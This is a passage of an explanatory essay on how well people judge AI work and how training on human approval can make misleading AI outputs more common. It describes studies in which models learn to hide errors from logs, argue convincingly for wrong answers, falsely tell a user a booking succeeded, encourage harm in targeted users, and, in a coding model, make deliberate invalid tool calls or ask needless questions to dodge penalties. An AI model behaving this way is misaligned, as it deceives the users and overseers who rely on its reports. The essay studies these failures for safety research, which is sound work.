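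In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed those conversations and suggest that a simple strategy may explain some of the gain on one of the two tasks, a test of factual knowledge called MMLU. A person can answer when she knows the answer and otherwise accept what the model says. Suppose she knows 40% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, while the model is right 65% of the time on both kinds of question. Alone, she scores 55%. If she defers to the model only when she doesn't know, she scores 79%, which is higher than either would score alone, without evaluating anything the model says.

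The transcripts fit this account. People who reached the right answer had exchanged fewer messages with the model than people who reached the wrong one (4.5 against 5.6 on average), and participants did best when they sent none. If careful questioning had exposed the model's mistakes, we might expect people who had longer conversations to do better. This evidence is not conclusive, because people probably also talk longer about harder questions. On the other task, which involved long stories that participants had no time to finish, conversation length made no significant difference, but the strategy would have been of little use there anyway.

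The gain from this strategy disappears once the model knows everything the person knows. Recchia and colleagues therefore ran two experiments on questions that few participants could answer themselves. In the preliminary experiment, 192 people recruited online discussed specialist questions with a language model. The model alone was wrong 25% of the time and people who simply talked to it were wrong 31% of the time, so their involvement made the answers worse. A second group first read the model's arguments for both possible answers and was wrong 27% of the time, not significantly different from the model alone. In a longer 2025 version, Recchia and colleagues report that reading both sides improved accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong.

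The main experiment gave people more time and access to outside evidence. In it, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 two-choice questions in contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Domain experts had verified the correct answers. For each question, the freelancers saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI tools. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research.

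Freelancers without the guidance were wrong 26% of the time and those with it 27%, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4's answers were wrong 25% of the time, so after roughly 16 hours of research each, the freelancers did about as well as if they had accepted every answer unread.

Their confidence is more worrying than the average. It rose after they read GPT-4's answer and again after they did their own research, even on the questions where GPT-4 was wrong. This may be because, as several participants explained in writing, they had looked for something that contradicted the AI, found nothing, and taken this as support for the answer. That inference is sound only if a contradiction would have been easy to find, and it mostly isn't for a layperson reading about surgery for 20 minutes. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its suggested research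 questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

The overall error rate limits how well people can have done on those 12 questions. If the unguided group accepted a share a of GPT-4's right answers and rejected a share b of its wrong ones, then 0.75a + 0.25b = 0.74. So if the freelancers accepted more than about 82% of the right answers, they rejected fewer than half of the wrong ones. They did have some ability to spot the mistakes, though, since their confidence moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong.

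Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested simple methods on lay judges and that stronger methods, such as debate over several rounds, may do better. They also say they know of no published experiment in which a method of this kind helped human judges more than seeing a leading model's answer and reasons. The debate results above don't settle whether debate can do so, because the comparison there was with an adviser who was wrong half the time.

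### Experts judging research

Some of the results closest to chance come from specialists judging research. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed researchers in natural language processing two descriptions of competing methods and asked which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. The published results determined the correct answer. Five researchers with relevant backgrounds judged each of 45 pairs and spent about nine minutes on each judgment.

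The experts' majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%). With so few pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 34% to 64%, so the experts may have been a little better or a little worse than chance.

The individual researchers agreed with the majority of their group 75% of the time. Five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time, because each person's vote counts towards it. The experts therefore shared some reasons for their choices, but those reasons did not predict the results. One such reason may be a preference for sophistication. Wen and colleagues found that the experts were often misled when the more mathematically complex idea was the one that didn't work. On such pairs they may well have done worse than guessing. Taking the majority of five did not prevent this, as one would expect if the preference was common.

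Predicting an experiment's result is harder than evaluating finished work because the evidence doesn't exist yet. But it resembles deciding which of an AI system's research proposals to pursue, a judgment developers may increasingly want help with. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied that judgment directly. Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

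Nobody knows which of these proposals would have led to better research, so Baig and colleagues measured how often the researchers agreed. Before the discussions, researchers from different pairs who compared two proposals for the same problem preferred the same one only 53% of the time. The final benchmark keeps 92 comparisons in which a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Estimated agreement with the other researchers on these comparisons is 77%. A stricter estimate gives 83%, but it covers only the 50 comparisons in which the same outside researcher had scored both proposals.

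Agreement says surprisingly little about error. Suppose that two judges are each right with probability q, independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

A = q² + (1 − q)²

and solving for q gives

q = (1 ± √(2A − 1)) / 2

If the agreement rate A is 0.77, then q, the probability that a researcher is right, is either 0.87 or 0.13. The higher value seems more plausible as a matter of common sense, but the agreement rate is equally consistent with both. If the researchers' errors are correlated, q need not be either value, because people who share a mistaken theory can agree all the time.

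Baig and colleagues attributed 17% of disagreements to someone misreading the proposal, which discussion can fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about matters of fact, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in many of these cases at least one side must be wrong. The researchers who judged the proposals had 90 minutes to read and score those for five problems and another 60 minutes to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on the online announcement of *TASTE* objected that this is too little time to form a considered opinion. The researchers might agree more if they had longer, though time did not help Recchia's freelancers much.

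### When the experts' own answers are wrong

In some recent cases in theoretical physics, the human judge was wrong and the AI was right. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations from physicists, each with the contributor's own solution. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a final score of 49. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they went back to the contributors, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. In every such case, the corrected solution matched the model's answer.

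Chandra and colleagues don't say how many solutions needed correcting, so we can't calculate an error rate from their report. It does show that specialists can be wrong about problems they chose and solved themselves, and that a capable model can reveal the error. These mistakes were found because the model's answers differed from the contributors', so a mistake that both made would still be in the answer key.

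In a larger audit, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed 308 model answers from six benchmarks that had been marked wrong. They blamed the model in only 19 cases. They blamed the benchmark in 194, because the reference answer was wrong or the question was ambiguous or incomplete, and the grading program in 95, because it had failed to recognise a correct answer. On the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions written by specialists, they blamed the model in 8 of 98 cases.

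So about 94% of the audited rejections were unfair to the model. This looks like judgment far below chance, but it is mostly an effect of the base rate. Just as most approvals can be wrong when sound work is rare, most rejections can be wrong when unsound work is rare. The wrong share of rejections is

p(1 − t) / (p(1 − t) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

The careful reviewer who approves 90% of sound programs and 20% of unsound ones makes few mistakes overall. But if 95% of the programs are sound, then out of every 1,000 she wrongly rejects 95 and rightly rejects 40, so 70% of her rejections are wrong. The audit's design made the imbalance stronger. On four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues examined only questions on which every attempt by a strong model had been marked wrong, and consistent failure by a strong model is a sign that something is wrong with the question.

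The share of all questions with a fault is a better measure of the specialists' reliability. The audit removed 86 of the 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, or 43%, although the physicists had looked at fewer than half of them. Not all of the removed questions had a wrong answer in the key, since an ambiguous question may have a good answer under the reading its author intended. Seeing the model's answers may also have swayed the reviewing physicists. Recchia's freelancers became more confident in an AI's answer after checking it, even when it was wrong. Physicists working in their own subfields are presumably less susceptible, and for one benchmark they derived the reference solutions independently.

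### Below half, near half and above half

The table sorts the measured error rates. *TASTE* and *TheoPhysEval* are absent because neither provides one.

| Judges and task | Time or material | Source of truth | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Below half** | | | |
| Lay judges of AI debates about unseen stories (Khan and colleagues) | Three rounds | Readers of the full story | 12% |
| Student and other judges of human debates about unseen stories (Michael and colleagues) | 2.7 rounds on average | Readers of the full story | 16% |
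| Freelancers checking GPT-4 on law, surgery and Lojban (Recchia and colleagues) | 20 minutes of research | Domain experts | 26–27% |
| Lay judges of AI debates about COVID-19 claims (Rahman and colleagues) | About 11 minutes | Fact-checked scientific papers | 30% |
| **Near half** | | | |
| Five-expert majorities predicting which AI method works better (Wen and colleagues) | Nine minutes per expert | Published experiments | 51% |
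| **Above half** | | | |
| Lay judges of COVID-19 claims whose AI adviser argued for the false side (Rahman and colleagues) | About 11 minutes | Fact-checked scientific papers | 63% |
| Answer keys and graders rejecting models' physics answers (Ansari and colleagues) | Varied | Review by physicists | 94% of audited rejections |

Both results above half come from sets selected using the truth or the verdict. Rahman's 63% covers only sessions in which the AI was wrong, and Ansari's 94% covers only answers that had already failed. Each is a majority-error regime because most verdicts in the stated set are wrong, but neither shows judges doing worse than guessing on a mixture of sound and unsound work. That would require f to exceed t, which it did not in the COVID-19 study. The clearest cases of people falling below chance on an ordinary two-way choice are still trivia questions like the one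 about Philadelphia.

This should give developers only limited comfort. If an AI system makes a mistake and argues for it well, the relevant cases are those in which the adviser is wrong. Whether a student model learns the mistake depends partly on how often people approve of it in those cases, and an f of 63% means they would reward it more often than not.

### The tasks nobody can score

Measuring each of these error rates required someone who knew the right answer, or a later result that revealed it. Khan and Michael withheld the story from the judge but had access to it themselves. Recchia chose questions that laypeople couldn't answer but a surgeon or a lawyer could, and Wen used the results of experiments that other people had already run. In each case the work was too hard for the judge but not for everyone. The original worry was about work that is too hard for everyone, where researchers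 have no correct answer to compare the verdicts with.

Suppose that researchers can establish the truth for 600 of 1,000 tasks and find that judges are wrong on 20% of those. The judges have made 120 known errors. On the other 400 tasks they may have made no errors or 400, so the overall error rate could be anything from 12% to 52%. In general, if a share m of the tasks has no known answer and the measured error rate on the rest is r, the overall rate e satisfies

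(1 − m)r ≤ e ≤ (1 − m)r + m

More data on the 600 tasks will make r more precise but will not narrow this range. Narrowing it requires either new ways of establishing the truth or an argument that the missing tasks resemble the others. Theoretical guarantees for debate that assume a limit on human error need such an argument.

There is reason to think the missing tasks are worse, because researchers prefer questions with undisputed answers, which are easier to judge. *TASTE* shows how strong the effect of such a filter can be, with agreement of 53% among unfiltered first impressions and 77% on the comparisons that survived. Michael and Khan applied a similar filter to the stories in the debate experiments, keeping only questions on which all the unhurried readers had agreed.

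But selection can also exaggerate error. The same story questions were in the pool because most readers with only 45 seconds had got them wrong. Those readers had four answers to choose from, so most would have been wrong even if they had guessed. The debate judges did far better once they had help. Wen's 45 pairs came from a part of the test set that the researchers describe as challenging, and Ansari's physicists looked for faults where they were most likely. Adding a few points to every published figure therefore wouldn't correct for selection.

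The correct answers sometimes emerge later, but slowly and unevenly. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found the flaw in 1890. A study in 1885 that measured mathematicians' reliability by comparing their verdicts with expert opinion would have counted their acceptance of the proof as correct. A flawed AI-written argument that persuaded every available expert would also be counted as correct until a person or another AI system found the mistake and could explain it to people who were already convinced.

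## Does training on human approval make misleading outputs more common?

In most of the experiments on human judges, the AI had not learned from the verdicts of the people it was trying to convince, but systems trained on human feedback do learn from such verdicts. Training makes similar work less likely when a reviewer notices a flaw and rejects the work, and more likely when she misses the flaw and approves it. Over many rounds, the flaws that remain are increasingly the ones she misses. This can happen even if neither the developer nor the model is trying to deceive her.

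### A plain attempt and a polished guess

Suppose a model can respond to hard programming tasks with either a plain attempt or a polished guess that handles the obvious examples and includes confident comments. Plain attempts are correct 30% of the time, and the reviewer approves 80% of the correct ones and 15% of the incorrect ones. Polished guesses are correct only 10% of the time, but the reviewer approves 90% of the correct ones and 70% of the incorrect ones.

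| Share of outputs | Plain attempt | Polished guess |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, and she approves | 24% | 9% |
| Unsound, and she approves | 10.5% | 63% |
| All approvals | 34.5% | 72% |
| Wrong share of approvals (W) | 30% | 87.5% |

Training on approval favours the polished guess, which wins approval about twice as often although it is sound only a third as often.

Suppose that each round of training multiplies the frequency of each strategy by its approval rate, then rescales the two frequencies to add up to 100%. Real training algorithms are more complicated, but they shift the mix in the same direction. Each round multiplies the ratio of polished guesses to plain attempts by 0.72/0.345, or about 2.1. If the model starts with 5% polished guesses, the mix changes as follows.

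| Rounds | Polished guesses | Approval rate | Sound outputs (p) | False-approval rate (f) | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 36% | 29% | 18% | 36% |
| 5 | 68% | 60% | 16% | 55% | 77% |
| 10 | 99% | 72% | 10% | 69% | 87% |

The reviewer judges each kind of program as well as she did at the start, but her false-approval rate nearly quadruples because the model now mostly writes the kind she judges badly. A developer who tracked only the approval rate would see it double and might conclude that the model had improved.

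The outcome depends on what else the model can do. Suppose it also had a strategy that was sound 80% of the time, and the reviewer approved 90% of the sound results and 30% of the unsound ones. She would then approve 78% of the results overall, and training would favour that strategy over the polished guess. Training would also favour the plain attempt over the polished guess if she approved fewer than about 28% of the unsound polished guesses. Misleading work is therefore most likely to spread on tasks where the model can rarely do sound work and the reviewer can rarely tell whether it is sound.

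Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general version. They study a common training objective that rewards high scores but penalises the model for moving far from its starting behaviour. In the ideal solution, the probability of each response is its starting probability multiplied by e^(βr) and rescaled, where r is the response's reward and β measures how hard training pushes. If a share s of the starting responses has some unwanted trait, training changes that share by

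s(1 − s)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among responses with the trait, m₀ the average among those without it, and Z the average over all responses. The trait spreads exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If the reward is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, this means that responses with the trait are approved more often than those without it, as the polished guesses are.

With finer-grained rewards, the comparison can change as optimization gets stronger. When β is large, a few very high-scoring responses can dominate m₁, so a trait that scores worse on average may still spread. The factor s(1 − s) is more reassuring because it is close to zero when the starting model almost never shows the trait.

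### Why a fixed set of labels is different

This selection requires outputs that change in response to feedback. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue about AI alignment, calls such schemes "dynamic" and contrasts them with a "static" one, in which people rate a fixed collection of outcomes. A reviewer may make systematic errors on that collection, and a student trained on her labels may learn some of them. But nothing is searching for new outputs that she would misjudge, so if she is wrong about 6% of the collection, that figure stays at 6%.

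The participant who draws this contrast then notices that it weakens if developers train a reward model on the fixed ratings. The AI system adapts to the reward model as it would have adapted to the person, and can exploit any mistakes the reward model has learned. The other participant replies that a reward model can safely be slightly inaccurate, but has to be approximately right everywhere.

Judgment errors that are rare before training may not stay rare, because training changes the outputs being judged. A reward model that correctly scores 94% of the programs in use today may be wrong about most of the programs a model writes after training against it.

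### A judge who sees only part of the work

Even a competent judge can approve bad work if she doesn't see all of it. Lang, Foote and colleagues analyse this case in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), using the example of an AI agent that installs software while the judge reads the log. The agent can divert error messages away from the log.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could be advantageous. Suppose the installation works half the time. A success is worth 4 points, a failure with a visible error −2, and a failure with a hidden error −3, because nobody knows to repair it. Not attempting the installation is worth 0. Installing openly is then worth (4 − 2)/2 = 1 point on average, and installing with errors hidden is worth (4 − 3)/2 = 0.5.

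When the log doesn't mention the installation, the judge can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure. If she thinks a hidden failure has probability h, she values such a log at −3h. Hiding errors therefore appears to her to be worth (4 − 3h)/2 on average. This is more than 1 whenever h is below two thirds, and training on her preferences then teaches the agent to hide its errors. In Lang and colleagues' simulation of a similar example, the agent's behaviour switched at exactly the level of suspicion their theory predicted.

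Their main theorem generalises this. Let J be the average true value of what an agent does and J_obs the average value as it appears to the judge. Then

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

where E⁺ is the average amount by which she overrates outcomes and E⁻ the average amount by which she underrates them. Now compare the behaviour that is truly best with the behaviour that looks best, and suppose that neither is best on both measures. Moving from the first to the second raises J_obs and lowers J, so E⁺ − E⁻ must increase. Either E⁺ has gone up, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or E⁻ has gone down, which they call overjustification. An overjustifying agent makes its good work more visible at the expense of its actual performance, for instance by filling the log with success messages that the judge would rather not read.

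The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, a judge who tends to prefer whatever looks more valuable, and observations that the true state of affairs fully determines. It does not show how large the inflation will be. The judge also doesn't know how the trained agent behaves. If she did, and reasoned perfectly, she would learn that silence in the log always means a hidden failure, so h would be 1 and the trick would stop working. Real judges may partly learn this, but a reward model trained on their earlier verdicts won't reflect it until developers collect new ones.

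A possible remedy is to tell the learning algorithm what the judge can and cannot see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations where ordinary training had failed. The agent learned the best behaviour in three, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. The method requires a good model of the judge's beliefs, which may be hard to obtain outside a simulation. It can also fail when the judge would give the same feedback under different true preferences.

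### An experiment with human evaluators

These arguments show that training on approval can make false approvals more common. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with real people by asking evaluators to judge the outputs of small open models before and after RLHF.

One task used QuALITY, which has questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other task used APPS, which has difficult programming problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.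 Evaluators on both tasks earned more for correct verdicts.

Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions for each task. For QuALITY, several readers without a time limit had determined the correct answers. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, which numbered 34 on average.

The question-answering model was trained in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model learned from people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. A pilot study had found that evaluators mostly relied on simple tests of their own, writing 2.4 per program on average.

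| Setting | Wrong verdicts before | After | False approvals before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The false-approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they compare judgments on the same questions. The models' correctness barely changed in any setting, but the share of outputs that evaluators approved rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points respectively.

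These figures also show how many of the extra approvals were false. A new false approval raises both the approval rate and the error rate, while a new correct approval raises the approval rate and lowers the error rate. If correctness stayed constant, the increase in false approvals, as a share of all outputs, is therefore half the sum of the increases in the two rates. For programs, this is (14.3 + 14.4)/2, or about 14 points, so practically all of the extra approvals went to wrong programs. With the general reward, false approvals account for about 8 of the 9 extra points. With the task-specific reward, false approvals rose by about 11 points, while correct approvals fell by about 5.

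In that last setting, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time. Lay judges of COVID-19 claims did as badly only when the AI argued for the false side, whereas these evaluators saw an ordinary mix of right and wrong answers.

Evaluators seem to have tried as hard after the models were trained as before. They used the full three minutes on questions both times, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). But the outputs had changed. The trained question-answering models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model's wrong programs often passed all the evaluators' tests and were harder to read. In one example, its program passed 27% of the benchmark's tests and the original model's passed 58%, but only the original model's program failed the evaluators' tests.

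Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding correctness. The models then became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused much of the problem.

### A model that could not read the passage

The flaws in the question-answering experiment were larger than the paper had indicated. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post in the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the original code and found that it cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens during training. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from the shortened ones.

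The reward model was given the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the passage. It could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check whether the argument or the answer was correct. In most cases, the model being trained didn't have enough information to find the right answer either. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

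They then fixed the general-reward setting. They gave both models the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to 50%.

To separate the causes, they kept the new model but again left out part of the passage. Accuracy stayed near chance, so the improvement required the full passage. In the original setup, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose. It did not fall here, so that decline also depended on the older model or other details of the training.

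The programming experiment had milder problems. About a third of the prompts were cut short, and the model's 384-token output limit may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment or the one with the task-specific reward. They also did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often people would approve the repaired model's wrong answers.

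Wen and colleagues replied that they deliberately limited the reward model's information, because people with little time cannot check a long text against every answer. They said that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software, and that many companies may lack the computing power to avoid it. They still regard the misleading behaviour as unintended, but say that intention is a matter of degree and describe the trained system as a "model organism", a system built to exhibit a problem so that researchers can study it.

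The reply is a reasonable defence of using a judge who can't check the work, since that is the case of interest. It is less convincing as a defence of using a model that can't read the question's source, because a developer who discovered that most training questions were unanswerable would normally fix them. The original paper mentioned neither restriction when it said that the behaviour emerged from "standard, innocuous practices".

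The human measurements are still valid. People approved more wrong outputs after training, including wrong programs, and the programming reward was at least some evidence of correctness. The experiment therefore shows that training on a stand-in for human approval can raise f when real people judge the outputs. It gives little indication of how much f rises in well-run training, especially when the model can find the right answer.

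The repaired run fits the example of the two strategies. Once the model could read the passage, it could answer correctly, and the reward favoured doing so. In such a case, a rise in f might not even make wrong approvals more common. Suppose accuracy rises from 49% to 72%, people approve 70% of right answers throughout, and f rises from 47% to 70%, as in the original study. Wrong answers' share of approvals would still fall from 41% to 28%. On tasks that remain beyond the model's competence, no gain in accuracy would offset the rise in f.

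### How much does preference training contribute?

Much of the other evidence concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them even when they are wrong. Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models encourage it. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

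The researchers then generated several new responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more candidates increased agreement with false beliefs on the prompts where agreement scored higher, as the theory predicts, and reduced it on the others. The reward models scored correction higher on most prompts, so stronger selection makes models more sycophantic only on the minority where the reward is wrong.

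Preference training may also get too much of the blame for sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models on three measures of sycophancy after each stage of training. Developers usually fine-tune a model on examples of good responses before preference training. After this fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and three of those four were in the OLMo 3 family.

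This is good evidence that preference training is not the main source of sycophancy in these models. Human approval may still contribute, because people or existing models write the examples for the earlier stage and may favour agreeable ones. Sycophancy scores don't measure f on hard tasks. A model could learn to write faulty programs that pass a reviewer's tests without becoming more agreeable.

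People's ratings appear to penalise some accurate behaviour. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), about 400 participants discussed policy questions or revised emails with one of four versions of the same model. On a separate test in which a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers, a version instructed to be objective was right 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60%, and a highly sycophantic version 9%. Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others.

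However, participants did not rate the highly sycophantic version significantly above the ordinary one. Training on these ratings would push the model away from the objective style but create little pressure to make it more agreeable than it already is. The accuracy figures come from a separate test, so participants were not necessarily penalising correct answers they had seen.

### Systems trained on their users' reactions

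Chandna and colleagues distinguish paid annotators from users and accept that training on user feedback has already produced misleading behaviour in deployed systems. Users generally rate responses to their own requests, often with a click, and may have little chance to check them.

In an earlier study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a chatbot on positive and negative ratings from users played by other language models. In one scenario, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to discourage the user from making the trip. This scenario closely resembles Lang and colleagues' example of hidden error messages.

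In another scenario, simulated users sought support for harmful behaviour such as drug use, and only some of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging it. Even when these were only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged the behaviour, while giving the others appropriate advice. Errors that were rare in the feedback overall were therefore common among the users the chatbot learned to target. Real users may behave differently from simulated ones, and the researchers made the two groups fairly easy to tell apart.

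The best-documented case in a deployed system is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. After the rollout finished on 25 April 2025, the model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

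OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions. The test relied on users' judgment, as the new reward did, so it was likely to share the reward's errors. The ratings were probably not the only cause, since OpenAI believes that several changes together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

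Users' reactions can still help to find problems. In a later analysis of ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI found that the model was about twice as likely to have broken the company's published rules for model behaviour in conversations where the user's mood had worsened. AI judges also found some misbehaviour that users apparently could not detect, so user ratings would not discourage it.

Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, relies on such reactions more directly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses as often as every five hours. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as one for reading files. Composer learned to make such requests deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail, because doing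 so avoided a negative reward. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking unnecessary questions, since it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written.

Both tricks exploited gaps in how the company turned users' behaviour into rewards, and neither fooled a user into approving bad code. The company corrected both problems. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with when real users are trying to get work done than in a simulation, where a model that cheats gets a higher score. In a comparison between versions, the retraining increased the share of the model's edits that users kept by 2.3% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.1%.

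These gains suggest that feedback from use can improve a model as well as mislead it. But Cursor generally receives the feedback within an hour of an edit. If a billing program loses refunds only at the end of the year, the user will probably have kept the code, and the model will have been rewarded for it, months before anyone notices the bug.

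## Why are misleading cases compared to minority groups, and how far does the comparison hold?

A model rewarded for the faulty billing program could get better at writing programs that look good to users, or better at writing programs that work, with this one as an exception. Nearly all the programs that users keep both look good and work, so the rewards alone do little to determine which skill the model learns.

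Research on spurious correlations deals with the same ambiguity. Looking good and being good mostly occur together, as cows and pasture do in photos. The minority group consists of flawed work that a reviewer approves because it looks good and sound work that a reviewer rejects because it looks wrong. Burns and colleagues make this connection, describing weak-to-strong training as a particularly difficult case of removing bias from training data because nobody knows what the bias is.

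### Why a capable student might ignore the exceptions

Burns and colleagues argue that a model that can write complicated code should also know whether the code does what the user asked. If the model has a clear concept of working code and no equally simple concept of what a particular reviewer approves, the concept of working code accounts for nearly all the labels, and the model can treat the rest as noise.

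Some of their results support this. Larger students copied their supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them. On language tasks, stopping training when the student's true accuracy peaked raised the PGR by 15 percentage points over training to the end. This suggests that students learn the task first and many of the mistakes later. A developer without correct answers can't find that peak, and stopping when the student best matched the supervisor's labels gained only about 5 points. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) reports a similar order of events in a simplified mathematical model. When data were plentiful, the student corrected wrong labels early in training, but further training could make it worse again.

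Burns and colleagues also tested whether the right answer could be read from the student's internal activations. They fitted a linear classifier to the activations using correct labels, and it was right 72% of the time. After they fine-tuned the student on the supervisor's partly wrong labels, a classifier fitted in the same way was right 78% of the time, close to the 82% that came from fine-tuning on correct labels. The flawed labels had made the right answer easier to find in the activations, but the researchers still needed correct labels to find it.

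### The reviewer's labels reverse the roles

A photograph of a cow on a beach is unusual, but its label, "cow", is correct. It is useful in training because a network that relies on pasture to recognize cows will misclassify it and have to change. A false approval has the wrong label, so training on it reinforces the model's error.

In the earlier batch of 1,000 programs, the reviewer approves all 900 sound ones and 60 of the 100 unsound ones. Suppose she approves exactly the programs that look good to her.

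| Programs | Looks good | Is sound | Correct label | Her label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | Yes | Yes | Approve | Approve |
| 60 | Yes | No | Reject | Approve |
| 40 | No | No | Reject | Reject |

With correct labels, the rule "approve what is sound" fits all 1,000 programs, and "approve what looks good" fits 940. With her labels, "approve what looks good" fits all 1,000, and "approve what is sound" has 60 exceptions.

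Real reviewers are less consistent than this. They get tired, and two of them may disagree about the same program, so neither rule would fit every label. However, random errors worsen the fit of both rules about equally, while systematic errors worsen only the fit of soundness. A student may still learn soundness if that is much the simpler rule for it, even though it would then get 60 labels "wrong". The hope therefore depends on the reviewer's taste being hard for the student to represent, but Burns and colleagues expect future models to represent human behaviour well.

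### Training that gives exceptions more weight

The standard remedies for spurious correlations make a model pay more attention to the minority group. With correct labels this works well.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a set of images made by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network trained to minimise average error, as is usual, classified 97.3% of test images correctly, but only 60.0% of those in its worst group.

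Their method, group DRO (for "distributionally robust optimization"), requires someone to record the background as well as the bird in every training image. This sorts the images into four groups. Training then minimises

max over groups g of (average loss on group g)

where the loss is a penalty for poor predictions. A large network can fit every training image and so have almost no loss in any group, which leaves the method little to work on. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also limited how closely the network could fit the data, and worst-group accuracy rose to about 85%.

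The same kind of limit had the opposite effect on ordinary training. The network still classified 95.7% of test images correctly, but its accuracy in the worst group fell to 21.3% because it had kept the rule that fitted most images and lost the exceptions. This is a failure when the task is classifying bird photographs, but a developer training on a reviewer's labels might want this result, provided that soundness is the rule the network keeps.

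Sorting the 1,000 programs by soundness and by the reviewer's verdict gives groups of 900, 60 and 40, and the 60 are the programs she misjudged. A model that approves exactly the sound programs matches all of her labels in the other two groups but none in the group of 60, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. A model that copies the reviewer scores 100% in every group. Group DRO would therefore push the student towards copying her mistakes.

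A developer who knew which programs were sound would correct the labels. Without that knowledge, the developer might group the programs by appearance and verdict. But the groups where appearance and verdict differ would be empty, so the method would have nothing to correct.

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, removed the need to record the background of every training image. Their method has two stages:
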